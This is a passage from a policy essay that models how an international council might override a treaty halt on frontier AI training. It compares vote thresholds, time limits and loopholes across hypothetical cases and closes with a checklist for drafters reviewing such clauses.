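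The 120 days fit this case badly. If the original estimate was right, the rival will finish its model around day 154, more than three weeks after the security teams lose access to theirs. The gap is less serious than it seems because the teams' repairs will last. Lasting effects of a suspension are usually a problem, but these help the people defending the hospitals. The council could also hold back some of the 120 days until there is better evidence of when the rival will finish.

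If the rival turns out to have had nothing, people can blame the government that supplied the evidence, the two reviewers and the eleven members who voted yes, but there will be little to complain about because nobody trained the model. The council faces more risk if the rival finishes in three months and attacks. The eight members who refused to allow training will be on record, and they will struggle to show that more training wouldn't have helped.

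### Case three: ten members already want the run to continue

Suppose the halted developer employs 30,000 people and is building data centres in four member states. The test was sound, and a second test has confirmed its result. The developer has completed 3 × 10²⁶ operations of a planned 5 × 10²⁶, and its lenders may demand their money back if it doesn't finish. Ten governments have already promised to vote for an override, though no one has started writing the findings.

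The request becomes public on day 3. By day 9 the council has to publish a ground, which is easy because the job losses would be real. It also has to explain why no safer option would do, which is harder because the members could lend the developer enough money to survive the halt. That would save most of the jobs without any training. The council writes in its findings that the loan would cost too much.

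On day 10 the council votes ten to five to let the developer resume training and sell access to the unfinished model. If the developer's data centre is as large as the largest known today and runs at half its maximum speed, training reaches the limit of 10²⁶ operations on day 13. Training then stops with the run four fifths complete, but the sales continue.

On day 63 the council votes on an extension. The same ten members support it, but an extension needs twelve votes, so the halt returns on day 70 and the developer has to cut off its new customers.

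The clause therefore failed to prevent a bad override, though its limits reduced the damage. Ten governments overrode the halt for 60 days, and the developer now has a more capable model than the one that set off the alarm. If the clause had required twelve votes for any further training, and ten for everything else, the five opponents could have stopped the training. But the developer's government would then have had a stronger reason to leave, so drafters have to choose whether to risk losing a member or allow some dangerous training.

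This case also shows a gap in the draft. On day 64 the ten supporters can't get an extension, but nothing in the six paragraphs stops them from raising the trigger from ten tasks to fifteen, which would end the halt without an override on the record.

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a similar gap, which widens when members are absent. Changing the training limit takes only a majority of those present and voting, and the Executive Council can meet with ten of its fifteen members. Six votes could therefore raise the limit for everyone, while exempting one activity still takes ten votes.

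A seventh paragraph would close the loophole. It should require twelve votes to change the trigger, the test or the method of counting, and no change should apply to a model already under a halt.

### The same case with a simple majority

Now suppose eight votes can set the halt aside for 60 days at a time, as often as the council likes, with no findings and no limit on training. The council votes on day 3, again by ten to five, and the developer resumes on day 4. It finishes the run on day 10, the day it would have restarted under the illustrative clause.

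| | Illustrative clause | Simple majority, renewable without limit |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | Ten in favour, with none to spare | Ten in favour, two more than necessary |
| What the council publishes | Test result, ground, safer options and each member's vote | Nothing, unless it chooses to |
| Training resumes | Day 10 | Day 4 |
| Further training | 10²⁶ operations, ending on day 13 with the run unfinished | 2 × 10²⁶ operations, finishing the run on day 10 |
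| Vote on day 63 | Fails, because ten is fewer than twelve | Passes, and would pass if two supporters changed their minds |
| Time outside the halt in two years | 60 days, and never more than 120 | All but the first four days, if the council keeps renewing |
| Blame if the model does serious harm | Falls on ten named members, any one of whom could have prevented the override | Spreads thinly, since each supporter can say the vote would have passed anyway |
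| Blame if the model was harmless | Falls on the five who refused the extension | Hardly arises |

Under the simple-majority rule, the council would have to renew the override twelve times in two years. If each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the override would last 1,200 days on average.

Israel's experience suggests that shorter periods wouldn't help much. Its general state of emergency has been in force since 1948. The Knesset once extended it for only six months, then for a year, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset votes to extend state of emergency for another year*. A separate emergency covers the home front. *‘High likelihood of attack’* (Eichner, 2026) describes the defence minister's request, made when no restrictions on civilians were in effect, to extend it until 3 November, a week after an election. A Knesset committee still had to approve the request.

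Israel's governments faced real threats, and JNS describes their use of the general emergency powers as measured, so this doesn't prove that the renewals were wrong. But when more than two thirds of a parliament misses a renewal vote, few members can be treating it as a real decision. An AI council with more urgent business might pay as little attention to its twelfth renewal.

### A checklist for reviewing a clause

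- *Changing the trigger.* Who can change the trigger, the test or the way of counting, and does this take fewer votes than an override? Work it out for the smallest number of members who can hold a valid meeting.
- *Models already under a halt.* Can a new trigger free them?
- *Scope.* Does the halt cover running the model as well as training it, and does it cover saved copies and successors?
- *Default.* What happens if a vote fails, or if nobody calls one?
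- *Absences.* Does the required number of votes refer to all members or only to those who vote?
- *Longest possible suspension.* Add up every check, suspension and extension that one developer could get, including any it could get by giving the model a new name.
- *Most possible training.* How much could the largest existing data centre do in that time? If the answer is a complete run, the end date offers little protection.
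- *Corrections.* Who decides that a test was wrong, and do the testers recheck the failures as well as the successes?
- *Emergencies.* Can a hospital get access within hours, and could a developer use the same route to continue training?
- *Reasons.* Would the published findings still make sense with a different model's name in them?
- *Names.* Can the public find out who voted to lift the halt, who voted to keep it and who stayed away?
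- *Liability.* Can a developer use the suspension as a defence if its model hurts someone? South Africa forbids emergency laws that excuse the state or anyone else from responsibility for unlawful acts.
- *Leaving.* Does a notice of withdrawal end the suspension, or can a government use one to wait out the other?
- *A hostile majority.* Assume that the supporters of a bad override already have the votes for a first suspension. How much can the developer do before they need anyone else's consent?
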